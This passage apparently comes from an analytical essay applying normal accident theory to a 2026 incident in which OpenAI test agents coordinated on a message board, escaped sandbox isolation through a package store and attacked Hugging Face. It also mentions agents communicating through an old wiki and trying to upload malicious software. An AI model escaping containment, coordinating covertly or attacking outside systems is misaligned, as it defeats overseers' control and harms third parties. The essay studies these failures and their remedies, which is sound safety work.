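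This arguably makes normal accident theory more pessimistic, because a complex system contains many hidden paths that chance would hardly ever find, and a thousand persistent agents will find some of them. Tests also become a worse guide to how often agents will fail. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer, so a failure rate measured on short, easy tasks would underestimate the rate on long, hard ones.

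The opposing case is stronger, at least for this breach. Engineers who know that something is looking for gaps don't have to predict which gap it will find. Horatau's browser designers assume that an attacker will get out of the sandbox, and they limit what the attacker can reach afterwards. Leveson would define the dangerous state as "an agent can reach an outside network" and put independent limits on it. OpenAI's repair plan uses this approach, with two separate layers of network isolation so that a flaw in one should not defeat the other. OpenAI could have done this in April without foreseeing the package store's role.

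That reply has limits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last. Extra layers of security also add more software that agents can search for vulnerabilities.

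The agents also did not all behave the same way. Most of those OpenAI launched never posted on the message board, and about 500 of those that did took no part in the attack. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes an agent that refused because, in the investigators' paraphrase, it considered what another agent was doing malicious. If training and circumstances can lead an agent to refuse, then AI agents do not inevitably search for gaps, and changing the agents is a remedy alongside changing the sandbox, an option Perrow did not have with valves.

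### Other tests and shared causes

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in 2026 in which agents under test took unauthorised actions. Kapoor and Narayanan mention others at OpenAI, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate and agents that tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point to incidents at Anthropic and to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. The number of incidents does not show whether any of them was a normal accident. For each one, an investigator would need to know which failures combined and whether anyone had foreseen them.

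Several incidents occurred within a few months, but there is no good evidence that the attack on Hugging Face was connected to the others. One possible common cause is a shared contractor, Irregular, which was involved in some of the other incidents, as was the UK institute. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, notes that OpenAI later described those incidents as separate from the attack. Although that is one company's statement, a contractor's involvement in two incidents does not show that the same fault caused both.

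A shared contractor would also not be enough for a common-mode failure, because two companies' sandboxes are not backups for each other. If the same mistake opened both, one cause would have produced two accidents. This would be a common-mode failure in the full sense if somebody had relied on the sandboxes being independent, for example a regulator who took one company's clean record as a check on another's.

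Shared tests are more likely to cause trouble than shared contractors. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and at OpenAI those tasks drove agents to look for a way out. Any developer that runs the same tasks on persistent agents creates the same pressure. The practice of switching off safeguards to measure a model's full ability does too. Developers have a good reason for doing this, but it removes protection just when they are asking a model to attack something.

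The evidence for common-mode failure is much stronger inside OpenAI. The protections meant to keep agents away from each other and from the internet both depended on the same store. Hundreds of the agents were also copies of one model, which was another common cause. Townhall plays the incident down by saying that there was no army of rogue systems, only one model that OpenAI had run 1,200 times. This is not quite accurate, since at least two models took part. Running many copies of a model is also not reassuring, because copies share their faults, which was Scharre's worry about fleets of identical weapons.

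It is harder to establish whether the incidents at different companies share a deeper cause in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need the models themselves, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand transcripts but could not investigate the earlier incidents in training, where the behaviour began according to OpenAI's report.
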